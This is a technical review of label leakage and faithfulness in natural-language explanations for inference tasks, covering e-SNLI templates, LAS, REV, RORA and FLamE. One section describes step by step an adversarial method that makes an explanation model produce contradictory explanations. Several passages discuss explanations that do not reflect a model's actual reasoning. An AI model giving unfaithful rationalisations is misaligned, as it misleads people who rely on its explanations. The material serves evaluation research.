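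Here are three made-up explanations for the embracing women, whose correct label is neutral:

| Text | Reveals "neutral" | Supports "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| "Two women who embrace could be friends, so they are not necessarily sisters." | Yes | Yes |
| "Just because they are sisters doesn't mean they are women." | Yes | No |
| "The hypothesis may or may not be true." | Yes | No, it only restates the label |

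An explanation-only classifier would probably label all three correctly. The claim that sisters may not be women is false and gets the implication backwards. But it has the form of a neutral explanation, so training on it might still raise accuracy. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change the content and the template separately.

### Using templates to make a model contradict itself

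Camburu and colleagues used their template list in 2019 to attack the strongest explanation generator from the 2018 paper, ExplainThenPredict with attention. The goal was to make it write two explanations that contradict each other for the same premise. The method has four steps:

1. Train a second model to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis. It recovered the exact original hypothesis for 32.78% of the test set.
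2. Take an explanation that the target model has written and generate statements that conflict with it, either by deleting a "not" or by moving X and Y into another label's template. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep."
3. Give each conflicting statement to the backwards model, along with the premise, to get a new hypothesis.
4. Give the premise and the new hypothesis to the target model, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the conflicting statements.

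In one case, the premise describes a guy snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model answered "entailment" and explained that "Snowboarding is done outside." For the new hypothesis, "The guy is outside", it answered "contradiction" and explained that "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The attack started from 9,824 test items and found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, or 540 after removing duplicates. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. Applied to all 540, that rate gives about 443 distinct pairs, a success rate of about 4.51%. The true number may be higher because the last step requires an exact match and misses paraphrases.

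The contradictions are rare in ordinary use. Camburu and colleagues found none in the first 50 test items, 20 explanations that mention women, or 16 that mention snowboarding. The model also handled some tricky reversals, explaining that not all birds are swans when the premise mentioned a bird, and that a swan is a bird when the premise mentioned a swan.

When a model produces a contradictory pair of explanations, it may have decided badly on at least one of the two inputs, or at least one explanation may not describe how it decided. The contradiction alone doesn't show which. The attack does show that this model could put the same content into opposite templates. In this system, the template also largely determines the label, because the classifier sees only the explanation. The model is an old LSTM, so the 4.51% figure is weak evidence about current systems.

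### Writing one explanation for each label

Label-conditioned generation, which Hase and colleagues call rationalizing, is easy to confuse with label-specific templates, but either can occur without the other. ExplainThenPredict uses templates without receiving a label, and a model asked to defend the label "neutral" could word its defence differently every time.

Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, has a separate explanation generator for each label. Each generator was trained on the e-SNLI explanations for its label, and so presumably learned that label's templates. NILE's classifier takes the premise and hypothesis as input, along with the generated explanations.

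The classifier is supposed to predict whether each explanation is valid for the pair. Kumar and Talukdar noticed that it could instead identify the label an explanation argues for, such as entailment, from the explanation's form alone, and then check whether that label fits the pair without using the explanation's content.

To block this shortcut, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the classifier had to score the right explanation above two others, drawn at random from pairs with the same label. These explanations all have the same form, so the classifier has to use their content. They then tested versions trained with and without these examples. In one test, they removed the premise and hypothesis. In another, they replaced each explanation with a random one that argued for the same label.

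| Version | Accuracy, normal input | Explanations only | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra examples, Independent | 91.6% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Without the extra examples, Aggregate | 91.6% | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| With the extra examples, Independent | 91.3% | 46.1% | 35.3% |
| With the extra examples, Aggregate | 91.2% | 40.7% | 31.6% |

"Independent" scores each explanation separately. "Aggregate" also lets evidence against entailment count towards contradiction, and vice versa.

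Without the extra examples, shuffling the explanations lowered accuracy by only 2.0 to 3.5 points, so the classifier's predictions depended little on whether an explanation was about the right pair. When the extra examples were included, shuffling reduced accuracy to roughly chance. A version that read all three explanations as one text, and had no extra training, depended even less on the explanations. It scored 91.7% with them and 91.2% without them.

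High accuracy from an explanation alone can be misleading evidence that the explanation is faithful. Researchers often rely on this test, but in the explanations-only column, the versions that relied on form scored higher.

The shuffling test has its own limit, because a random explanation is usually about something else, such as a dog or a truck, and the classifier could reject it on topic alone. An explanation like "Just because they are sisters doesn't mean they are women" is on topic and could still fool the classifier. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their fix does not rule out other biases. A harder test would use explanations with the right topic and template but bad logic.

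The explanations did not improve accuracy either. The versions with the extra examples scored about 91% on SNLI's test set, compared with 91.5% for a similar classifier that saw no explanations. On MultiNLI, they scored about 73% and that classifier scored 79%.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues wanted a score that rewarded an explanation for its content rather than for giving away the answer. They started from simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The observer, usually another model and here T5, predicts the output from the input x alone, from the explanation e alone, and from both.

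An explanation counts as leaking if the observer gets the model's output right from e alone. Within the leaking group and the non-leaking group, Hase and colleagues calculate how much the explanation helps:

LAS₁ = accuracy(x, e) − accuracy(x), over leaking explanations

LAS₀ = accuracy(x, e) − accuracy(x), over non-leaking explanations

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak:

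| Group | Size | Right from input alone | Right from input and explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 70 | 88 | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 5 | −10 points |

Overall, the explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 76% to 93%, a gain of 17 points. The leakage-adjusted score is only 5 points, because it gives the group of 10 non-leaking explanations the same weight as the group of 90 leaking ones.

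On SNLI, the adjustment changed the results a lot. When one T5 model gave its label and then explained it, the observer could predict its output from the input and explanation 99.97% of the time, but its LAS was only 4.34 points, close to the 4.31 for human explanations. A model that explained without seeing its own label scored −15.83, mainly because its non-leaking explanations misled the observer. The best model wrote an explanation for every candidate label, much as NILE does, and scored 6.74. Its 95% confidence interval is about ±4.5 points, so this is not good evidence that it beat the human explanations.

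LAS detects when explanations look helpful only because most of them leak, but it doesn't remove leakage from the leaking group. An explanation that says only "The label is neutral" raises the observer's accuracy and therefore LAS₁. The sentence about sisters who may not be women could have the same effect. The score is also fragile when nearly all explanations leak, as in e-SNLI, because the few that don't leak determine half of it, and it is undefined when all of them leak.

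Hase and colleagues also trained models to explain without leaking. With ŷ as the model's output and p as the observer's probability, the reward was:

α log p(ŷ | x, e) − (1 − α) log p(ŷ | e)

The explanation scores higher if it helps an observer who has the input, and lower if it gives the answer to an observer without the input. For one model on commonsense questions, a version of this training cut leakage from 85.58% to 75.21%. But only one of the four combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically significant change in LAS.

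### REV: information beyond a restatement

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with a vacuous one that merely combines the input and the answer. For an entailment pair, the vacuous explanation might be "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach." *REV* builds it from a template, then paraphrases it so that the evaluator can't just learn the template.

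They train two evaluators to predict the label y. One sees only the vacuous explanation b, and the other also sees the real explanation r. The score is:

REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

If the vacuous explanation gives the correct label a probability of 60% and the real one raises it to 90%, the score is log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. A score near zero means the explanation adds nothing useful, and a negative score means it lowers the label's probability.

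Human explanations scored 0.7943 on ECQA, a commonsense dataset, but only 0.0752 on e-SNLI. Three sets of model-generated explanations for e-SNLI scored between 0.0047 and 0.0079. Chen and colleagues attribute these low scores to label-specific templates, arguing that most of the explanations offer no reasoning.

Templates may partly explain the low e-SNLI scores, but the vacuous text could also be a cause. For an NLI pair, this text already states whether the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis. If the evaluator recovers the label from it with 98% confidence, even a perfect explanation can score at most log(1/0.98), or about 0.02, so the e-SNLI scores would be low however good the explanations were.

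REV can identify explanations that merely repeat the question and answer, which simulatability scores often rate highly. In a test on 230 ECQA items, it ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as crowd workers did. But REV doesn't measure whether an explanation is true, and it can give a high score to a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues used it to score the reasoning of two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, on commonsense questions. LaMDA answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-3 (59% versus 77%) but had a higher average REV score (0.99 versus 0.92).

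### RORA: making the evaluator ignore cue words

*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness in REV. REV's evaluators receive the original question only through the vacuous explanation, so an explanation can score well by repeating the question. In the paper's experiment, repeating the question scored 0.436.

Their own measure tries to train an evaluator that cannot benefit from leaked labels. It works as follows:

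1. Train a small, simple classifier to predict the label from the explanation alone. Because it is too weak to reason, it should rely on giveaway words. Calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions across the dataset, and flag the words above a threshold.
2. Remove the flagged words and have T5 fill the gaps once for each possible label. An explanation with "does not imply" might get "implies" in its entailment version. Each version keeps the item's original label as the training target.
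3. Train the evaluator on all the versions, with a penalty if it isn't equally well suited to each of them. The cue words now vary while the correct answer stays the same, so they are no longer useful.

The training loss adds up the evaluator's prediction loss L on each version v of the data, plus the penalty:

Σᵥ L(v) + λ · ‖gradient of L(v) with respect to a scaling factor w, at w = 1‖²

The penalty is large when simply rescaling the evaluator's output would improve its predictions on one version. A higher λ enforces more consistency. The final score compares this evaluator with a baseline that sees no explanation:

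RORA = average of [log p(y | x, r) − log p₀(y | x)]

For instance, if the baseline gives the right answer a 50% probability and the trained evaluator gives it 70%, the score is log(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34. A bare restatement that leaves the evaluator at 50% scores zero.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written facts for that question include "People can ride horses." The scales differ between columns, so values can be compared only within a column.

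| Text | LAS | REV | RORA without leakage controls | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Only the full version of RORA behaves as a leakage-proof measure should. Its score barely changes when the answer is added to the facts, and it is low for text that only states the answer. Each of the other measures gives at least one empty text a higher score than the human-written facts. RORA's scores for individual explanations also matched crowd workers' judgments better, with a modest correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV.

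The results depend on the settings. With a higher flagging threshold, more restatements got credit, while values of λ above 100 pushed every score towards zero. Jiang and colleagues also note that RORA doesn't measure whether explanations are factual or consistent. A false statement could score well if it helps the evaluator predict the right answer.

RORA could have a more basic problem with NLI, which was not among its test tasks. Jiang and colleagues recognise that leaked and legitimate information are often deeply entangled, and in a one-sentence NLI explanation the same words may carry both. "The answer is True" can be deleted from a StrategyQA rationale without damaging the reasons, but in "Women who embrace are not necessarily sisters", the words that most obviously reveal the label, "not necessarily", are also the point of the sentence. If RORA flags them, it could penalise a sound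 explanation along with an illogical one.

### Leakage in long reasoning traces

Some recent work still measures how much a rationale favours an answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) does this with pointwise mutual information, which is similar to PEX and also gives a high score to a rationale that just states the answer. The paper has separate scores for whether a rationale explains the chosen answer, concludes with it, and rejects the alternatives.

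For the long traces of current reasoning models, it is often useful to check when the answer appears. A trace that solves a problem must eventually reach the answer, so finding it near the end does not indicate label leakage. Researchers can cut the trace before the answer appears and test whether the earlier steps are useful. They cannot do this with a one-sentence explanation whose wording reveals the label throughout.

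*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) studies traces passed from one model to another. It defines leakage as the earliest segment that explicitly states the correct final answer. For competition mathematics, a program searches for the correct number. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, a language model looks for the complete answer and is instructed not to solve the problem or piece together partial clues. For the logic puzzles, another check records when each cell of the solution first appears.

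*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to a score for how much the beginning of a trace helps another model. An "answer-free" version of the score gives no credit once the beginning contains the answer. A trace therefore gets no credit for stating its answer, but it can still get credit for an early section that rules out three of four options without naming the fourth. The answer detector also doesn't check whether the steps before the answer are correct.

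Early answers can also show that a trace was written backwards from a known result. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a trace "answer-first" if the correct answer appears in the first 20% of its reasoning. In two comparisons, students trained on traces from a teacher that had seen the answer wrote answer-first solutions 48.7% and 45.2% of the time, compared with 36.5% and 35.8% for students whose teacher had not seen it. The students never saw the answers to the test problems, so they had learned the habit from how the training traces were written.

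The baseline of about 36% suggests that the measure also flags rationales that don't leak the answer. If the answer to a problem is 2, that number may well appear early by coincidence. The gap between the groups is therefore more informative than either rate. It also shows that leakage can affect how a trained model writes, even on problems where it isn't given the answer.

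## A study in which accuracy rose while most explanations were illogical

Explanations can make a classifier more accurate even when people judge most of them illogical. In *FLamE*, Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023) had GPT-3 write explanations for e-SNLI items, then trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa, to label the items given those explanations. RoBERTa got 84.3% of the labels right, compared with 78.3% without explanations. But when the three authors graded a sample, they judged that only 45% of the explanations written for the correct label supported it.

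Zhou and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa was mainly using label-specific templates. Their evidence makes this plausible for one of their two datasets but is weaker for e-SNLI, where accuracy rose most. The models date from 2019 to 2022, so the accuracy figures are outdated, but few later studies have tested the template hypothesis directly.

### An earlier failure

Zhou and Tan had tried a similar method without success two years earlier, in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021). They used HANS, an existing dataset designed to catch models that rely on shallow rules, such as the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. A program generates the items from 118 sentence patterns, and each item is labelled entailment or non-entailment.

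Zhou and Tan wrote matching explanation patterns and called the result e-HANS. In one item, the premise is "the psychologist by the programmers saw the essayist", the hypothesis is "the psychologist saw the essayist", and the explanation is "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist." When the hypothesis doesn't follow, the explanation contains the phrase "we do not know".

The researchers trained one copy of BERT, a 2018 language model, to write explanations and another to predict the label from the sentences and the explanation. With 16 training examples per pattern, and when tested on familiar words and patterns, the first model wrote explanations that scored above 90 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Yet the classifier consistently did worse with these explanations than without them, although correct explanations raised its accuracy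 sharply.

The generated explanations had faults in both content and wording. When the test sentences used new words, 99% of BERT's explanations mentioned people or places not in the input. For a premise about chaplains, a singer and an author, BERT wrote about psychologists, strategists and illustrators. It also left out "we do not know" in many explanations that needed it, especially for unfamiliar sentence patterns. This experiment therefore can't show whether the classifier lacked the right facts or a cue such as "we do not know".

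### How FLamE works

FLamE, short for few-shot learning from natural language explanations, separates writing explanations from classifying. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-3, Babbage (about 1.3 billion parameters) and Davinci (about 175 billion), on 16 examples per label, or 48 for e-SNLI and 32 for e-HANS. Each example included the correct label and its reference explanation.

The fine-tuned model then writes one explanation for each possible label, much as NILE's generators do. In the paper's example, the premise is that men are playing frisbee in the woods, and the question is whether a group is playing. GPT-3's explanation for "true" is "Men are playing a game of frisbee", for "false" it is "Frisbee is not a type of game", and for "maybe" it is "The men might be playing a game."

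RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, does the classifying. Zhou and colleagues used pattern-exploiting training (PET), an existing method that turns classification into filling in a blank. RoBERTa reads a line of this form:

premise? [blank], hypothesis because explanation

The model receives each of the three explanations separately, along with the premise and hypothesis. It uses its scores for "yes", "no" and "maybe" in the blank as the scores for the three labels.

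During training, the target is always the true label, even when the explanation argues for another one. With x as the premise and hypothesis, y as the true label and e(y′) as the explanation written for label y′, the loss is:

L = − Σ log p(y | x, e(y′)), summed over every label y′

Suppose RoBERTa gives the true label a probability of 0.9 with one explanation, 0.6 with another and 0.5 with the third. The loss is 0.11 + 0.51 + 0.69, or about 1.31. Training lowers this loss by making RoBERTa more confident in the true label whichever explanation it is given. Zhou and colleagues hoped that a poor explanation for a wrong label would be informative, because it might show that the label was hard for GPT-3 to justify.

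At test time, RoBERTa produces a score f for every combination of label and explanation, and the largest score decides the answer:

ŷ = the label y with the highest value of max f(y | x, e(y′)), where the maximum is over y′

Here are made-up scores for the frisbee item:

| Explanation read | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Score for "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for "true" | 4.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
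| Written for "false" | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Written for "maybe" | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The largest score is 4.1, so the answer is "yes". An explanation can also win for a label it wasn't written to defend.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues combined this classifier with a version given no explanations, so that the system would use the premise and hypothesis. This raised accuracy but makes the later experiments harder to interpret.

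### Where accuracy rose

The table gives the percentage of labels each system got right. In the "one explanation" rows, GPT-3 wrote a single explanation without being given a label.

| System | e-SNLI | e-HANS |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with PET, no explanations | 78.3 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa with PET, reference explanations in training only | 60.5 | 47.4 |
| FLamE, one explanation from Babbage | 68.4 | 70.5 |
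| FLamE, one explanation from Davinci | 73.3 | 69.0 |
| FLamE, Babbage explanations for every label | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| FLamE, Davinci explanations for every label | 84.3 | 71.9 |
| FLamE, reference explanations in training and testing | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, fine-tuned, no explanations | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, examples in the prompt, no explanations | 76.2 | 85.7 |

Generated explanations helped RoBERTa in only two of eight combinations, both of which used Davinci to write explanations for every label. The 17.6-point gain on e-SNLI reported in the paper's abstract is FLamE's improvement over Babbage doing the whole task itself. RoBERTa without explanations did slightly better than FLamE did with Babbage's explanations.

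The gain on e-HANS was only 1.2 points, and a later version of Davinci beat FLamE by almost 14 points on that dataset with just examples in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that Davinci may be good at copying the dataset's repetitive patterns.

The study presents the 94.5% and 100% scores as a sign that explanations contain useful new information. Label leakage is a simpler reason for much of that accuracy. In e-HANS, a classifier only has to check whether the explanation contains "not know" to predict the label.

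An item-by-item comparison with the no-explanation classifier shows where the gains came from:

| Outcome | e-SNLI | e-HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75.2% | 66.7% |
| Only FLamE right | 9.1% | 5.2% |
| Only the no-explanation classifier right | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Both wrong | 12.6% | 24.1% |

The six-point gain on e-SNLI is the difference between 9.1% and 3.1%. The paper doesn't report the number of test items, but about 130 would be enough for a difference of this size to be statistically significant. The e-HANS difference would need about 2,450 items, and probably more because items from the same sentence pattern resemble each other.

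Those calculations account only for the choice of test items. Training also adds variation, and Zhou and colleagues warn that two types of graphics card could give different results. They also tried training RoBERTa on five sets of explanations, and they report the highest of the five accuracies for each FLamE system. This suggests the figures are somewhat too high, which matters more for a gain of 1.2 points than for one of six.

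### The authors' ratings

Zhou and colleagues graded 20 items per condition themselves. Each e-SNLI item had three explanations, so they graded 20 explanations for true labels and 40 for false ones. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The researchers rated each explanation for logical consistency (whether it supports the true label), validity of assumption (whether it shows an understanding of the premise) and correct template (whether its wording suits the label GPT-3 had to justify).

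| Explanations | Logical consistency | Correct template | Validity of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Davinci, true label | 45.0% | 95.0% | 58.3% |
| e-SNLI, Davinci, false labels | 15.0% | 75.0% | 71.7% |
| e-SNLI, Davinci, no label given | 55.0% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| e-SNLI, Babbage, true label | 28.3% | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| e-SNLI, Babbage, false labels | 3.3% | 70.8% | 52.5% |
| e-HANS, Davinci, true label | 42.0% | 76.9% | 75.2% |
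| e-HANS, Davinci, false labels | 24.7% | 60.7% | 73.3% |

Even with 20 explanations, the difference between 45% and 95% is too large to dismiss as chance. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a margin of error for a percentage from a small sample. With p as the observed share, n as the sample size and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

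With n = 20, the interval is about 26% to 66% for logical consistency (p = 0.45) and about 76% to 99% for correct template (p = 0.95). The intervals don't overlap, so Davinci was almost certainly better at following the correct template than at giving logically consistent explanations. The calculation uses n = 20 rather than 60 because three people grading the same explanation don't provide three independent observations.

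It is less certain that most true-label explanations were illogical, since the interval for consistency extends well above 50%. If the false-label explanations are included, only 25% of the e-SNLI sample was logically consistent, but the study's design made that figure low. GPT-3 was told to defend two wrong labels for every item, and raters scored consistency against the true label, so even a good defence of a wrong label would fail. A low score for those explanations is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-3 reasons.

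### The argument for templates

Zhou and colleagues call label-specific cues the key reason that imperfect explanations improve classification. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-3's explanations made RoBERTa more accurate.
2. Most of the explanations don't support the true label.
3. Most of them do use the template for the label GPT-3 was defending.
4. When the content changes and the template stays, RoBERTa's predictions hardly change.
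5. So the templates are the main reason the explanations help.

The first premise holds for Davinci on e-SNLI. The second is reasonable, with the reservations above, but it doesn't rule out that good reasoning produced the gain. The explanations corrected RoBERTa on only 9.1% of items, and about 45% of the true-label explanations were logically consistent, so the corrected items could be the ones with good explanations. Zhou and colleagues didn't grade those items separately, and a random sample of 20 would contain about two of them.

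The ratings give some support to the idea that the third premise matters. Davinci's explanations were consistent more often when it wrote them without a label (55%) than when it wrote them to support the true label (45%), but FLamE was 11 points less accurate with the explanations written without a label. Templates fit this pattern better than logic does, because those explanations had correct templates less often. But RoBERTa also received only one explanation instead of three in that case, and the difference in consistency is well within the margin of error.

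The e-HANS error analysis gives more support to the role of templates. GPT-3's use of "not know" was right 100% of the time in the items that FLamE corrected, but only 15% of the time in those where FLamE introduced an error. However, the explanations for the corrected items were also much closer to the reference explanations overall (a BLEU score of 63.2 versus 21.6 for the true label), so they probably had better content as well as better cues. On e-SNLI, word overlap was slightly lower for the corrected items (8.9 versus 10.4), so the analysis gives no similar support there.

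### Changing the content

The fourth premise comes from two tests on explanations that Davinci wrote for every label. In the first, Zhou and colleagues took the explanation that produced the highest score and randomly replaced its nouns and its verbs ending in "-ing". For example, "The man is smiling, not frowning" could become "The sailor is creating, not working." In the second, they gave RoBERTa explanations written for a different item with the same label.

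| Change to the explanations | e-SNLI predictions that changed | e-HANS predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns and "-ing" verbs replaced, other explanations removed | 4.5% | 0% |
| Nouns and "-ing" verbs replaced, other explanations kept | 4.5% | 0% |
| Explanations taken from another item | 7.5% | 11.5% |

The study describes these effects as small. But RoBERTa still receives the original premise and hypothesis, and the system includes a classifier that does not use explanations. Most predictions would stay the same without the explanations, so 100% is the wrong benchmark for the size of these effects.

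A better comparison is with how often the explanations made a difference. On 12.2% of e-SNLI items (9.1% plus 3.1%), either FLamE or the no-explanation classifier was right and the other was wrong. They may also have given different wrong answers on other items. Replacing nouns and "-ing" verbs changed 4.5% of predictions, more than a third of 12.2%, and using another item's explanations changed 7.5%, more than half.

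On e-HANS, the classifiers with and without explanations disagreed on 9.2% of items. Using another item's explanations changed more predictions, 11.5%. That effect is hard to call small, but it doesn't show that content was responsible because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, another item's explanation may use a different template for the same label.

The tests also leave out the most useful figure, accuracy after each change. Replacing the nouns and verbs changed 4.5% of predictions on e-SNLI. If all of those went from right to wrong, accuracy would fall from 84.3% to 79.8%, removing three quarters of the gain. If equal numbers changed in each direction, the gain would stay the same.

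Another result from the same test suggests that RoBERTa was sensitive to the content of the explanations. After the replacement, the highest score came from an explanation written for a different label 45.2% of the time on e-SNLI, but only 1.5% of the time on e-HANS. On e-SNLI, RoBERTa often stopped relying on the altered explanation, even though it usually gave the same answer.

The e-HANS result for noun replacement is good evidence that RoBERTa ignored which people the explanations mentioned. The result is narrower than it looks, because most e-HANS verbs are in the past tense and so were not changed. Names of professions are also largely interchangeable in e-HANS, since whether a psychologist or a programmer saw the essayist does not affect the logic as long as the sentence structure is right.

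### When every label has its template

The template argument has a more basic problem. FLamE gives RoBERTa an explanation for every label on every item. If GPT-3 always used the right template for each label, every e-SNLI item would come with one entailment, one contradiction and one neutral template. The set would be the same whatever the correct label was, so RoBERTa couldn't identify that label from the templates alone.

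The loss function should also discourage RoBERTa from inferring the answer from the template, because the three explanations differ in wording but share the same target. RORA later used this idea deliberately to stop an evaluator from relying on cue words.

The templates can still help if GPT-3 doesn't always follow its instructions. In one e-HANS item, the premise is "if the essayist smiled, the photojournalist avoided the programmer", the hypothesis is "the essayist smiled", and the correct label is neutral. When prompted to justify entailment, GPT-3 still ended with "we do not know whether the essayist smiled." When prompted to justify neutral, it just repeated the premise. RoBERTa used the first explanation to correctly choose neutral. The phrase "we do not know" was informative because GPT-3 had produced it when prompted to justify the wrong label.

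The ratings suggest that this may have happened on e-SNLI too. Davinci used the right template in 95% of explanations for true labels and 75% of those for false ones. Babbage's rates were almost equal, at 73.3% and 70.8%, and its explanations did not improve RoBERTa. This fits the idea that templates are useful when a model follows them at different rates for true and false labels. But Davinci's 95% intervals, about 76% to 99% for true labels and 60% to 86% for false ones, overlap, so the difference is uncertain.

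Unequal compliance alone also seems to provide little information. If compliance is independent across explanations, a classifier given only which of the three used their assigned templates could do no better than choose at random among those that did. With compliance rates of 95% and 75%, it would be right about 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier could do better if it were also given the templates GPT-3 had used instead, but RoBERTa's input contains only one explanation at a time and doesn't include the label that explanation was meant to support.

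The other possible source of information is how well an explanation fits the input. "Frisbee is not a type of game" is false, and RoBERTa may have learned enough about frisbee in pretraining to discount it. In that case, RoBERTa would use both the template, where "is not" signals a contradiction, and the claim itself, and it would benefit from bad reasoning by recognising it as bad.

An appendix to the paper contains evidence that bears on this. Zhou and colleagues varied which explanations RoBERTa saw in training, while always testing it on Davinci's explanations for every label:

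| Explanations used to train RoBERTa | e-SNLI accuracy | e-HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci's, for every label | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Davinci's, for every label, plus reference explanations | 84.3% | 65.7% |
| Reference explanations only | 78.2% | 71.9% |
| Davinci's, for the true label only | 78.2% | 71.9% |
| Davinci's, for the true label only, plus reference explanations | 78.2% | 71.8% |

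On e-SNLI, the explanations helped only when training included some for false labels. When RoBERTa trained only on explanations for the true label, it could learn to read the answer from the template, but it did no better than with no explanations. This is evidence against the simplest version of the template argument, that accuracy rose because the templates revealed the label. It suggests that RoBERTa gained by learning to tell better explanations from worse ones, though it might have used unequal compliance to do so.

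The pattern was reversed on e-HANS, where accuracy was highest when RoBERTa trained only on true-label explanations, whose templates reveal the answer. Together with the noun test, this makes it more plausible that RoBERTa relied on cues there, but the benefit was only about one point. On e-SNLI, the combination with the no-explanation classifier scored 78.2% in all three cases, so close to that classifier's own 78.3% that the combined system may have largely ignored the explanations.

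### An experiment that would separate cue from content

Zhou and colleagues changed the content and kept the cue, but they never removed the cue and kept the content. A full experiment would do both, giving four versions of each explanation. For the embracing women, whose correct label is neutral, the versions might be:

| | Content about this item | Content about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral cue kept | "Embracing does not imply being sisters." | "Sailing does not imply being dentists." |
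| Neutral cue removed | "Friends embrace, and so do sisters." | "Dentists sail, and so do pilots." |

Researchers would rewrite the explanations for all three labels in this way, including those for false labels. The versions without cues would need the same range of sentence forms for every label, or "and so do" would become the new cue for the neutral label. Researchers could check this by training a classifier on those explanations alone. If it still predicted the label better than chance, they would have to find out whether a cue remained or the facts revealed the label.

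They would then train and test a separate RoBERTa on each version, without adding the no-explanation classifier, and report accuracy. Both versions in the top row should do well if cues produce the gain, and both in the left column should if content does. If RoBERTa's predictions depend on whether a claim fits the input, it may need both cues and content, and only the original explanations would help.

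With A as accuracy, the average effect of each factor and their interaction are:

- Cue effect = ½ [(A_both − A_content) + (A_cue − A_neither)]
- Content effect = ½ [(A_both − A_cue) + (A_content − A_neither)]
- Interaction = (A_both − A_cue) − (A_content − A_neither)

Suppose accuracy is 84% with both the cue and the content, 80% with the cue alone, 82% with the content alone and 78% with neither. The cue adds 2 points, the content adds 4, and the interaction is zero. The researchers would need about 700 test items to detect a 3-point difference between two versions with 80% probability, if 8% of items change between right and wrong. SNLI's test set is much larger than that, so most of the effort would go into writing good versions without cues and repeating the training enough times to average out random variation.

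Researchers may not be able to separate cue from content completely. For example, removing "not" from "Frisbee is not a type of game" turns a false claim into a true one. The experiment would work best for explanations whose facts researchers can state without naming the relation between premise and hypothesis.

### The authors' caveats and later tests

In their conclusion, Zhou and colleagues describe cues as essential and the probing experiment as proof, but in their discussion of the results they accept that templates may not be the only signal RoBERTa uses. They also say they don't mean to suggest that the explanations reflect the model's actual computation.

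They also acknowledge that they tested only two NLI datasets, one prompt for generating explanations, one classifier and one training-set size, and that they chose the training examples at random. They note that the human explanations used to train GPT-3 may have been poor. They warn that their findings may not apply to the multi-step reasoning used in arithmetic, because it differs from explanations in NLI.

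Yu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation-Aware Soft Ensemble Empowers Large Language Model In-Context Learning*, reran part of FLamE on newer models. They kept the explanations for every label and the rule of choosing the highest score, but replaced the fine-tuned RoBERTa with the prompted language model itself. Results on e-SNLI were mixed:

| Model | Examples without explanations | FLamE's rule |
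|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 51.1% | 49.3% |
| PaLM 2-S | 59.9% | 67.6% |
| PaLM 2-L | 87.4% | 83.2% |

Yu and colleagues infer that FLamE depends on fine-tuning a separate classifier. This is plausible, since without that step the model isn't trained to handle bad explanations. Their test omitted the step, so it isn't a full replication. *CRAVE* (2025) continues the original two-stage design in fact-checking. A large model argues both that a claim is true and that it is false, and a small fine-tuned model then decides.

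Explanations for every label can also help a stronger model without fine-tuning, though mostly on difficult data. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) gave GPT-4o eight examples with an explanation for each label and had it write an explanation for each label on new items. Its accuracy was about the same as with plain examples on SNLI (90.3% versus 91.0%) and HANS (88.9% versus 88.1%). It gained 6.1 to 6.7 points on the three parts of ANLI, for which people wrote hypotheses to fool earlier models. Honda and Oka didn't test whether the gains came from cues or content.

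Some later work suggests that form matters. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of explanations that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote for the examples in a prompt. It wrote one set without guidance and the other after seeing three human explanations from e-SNLI. Llama 2 70B scored 69.3% on SNLI with no explanations, 55.4% with the unguided set and 74.2% with the guided one. The human examples may have taught GPT-3.5-turbo a useful style, but they may also have led it to give better reasons.

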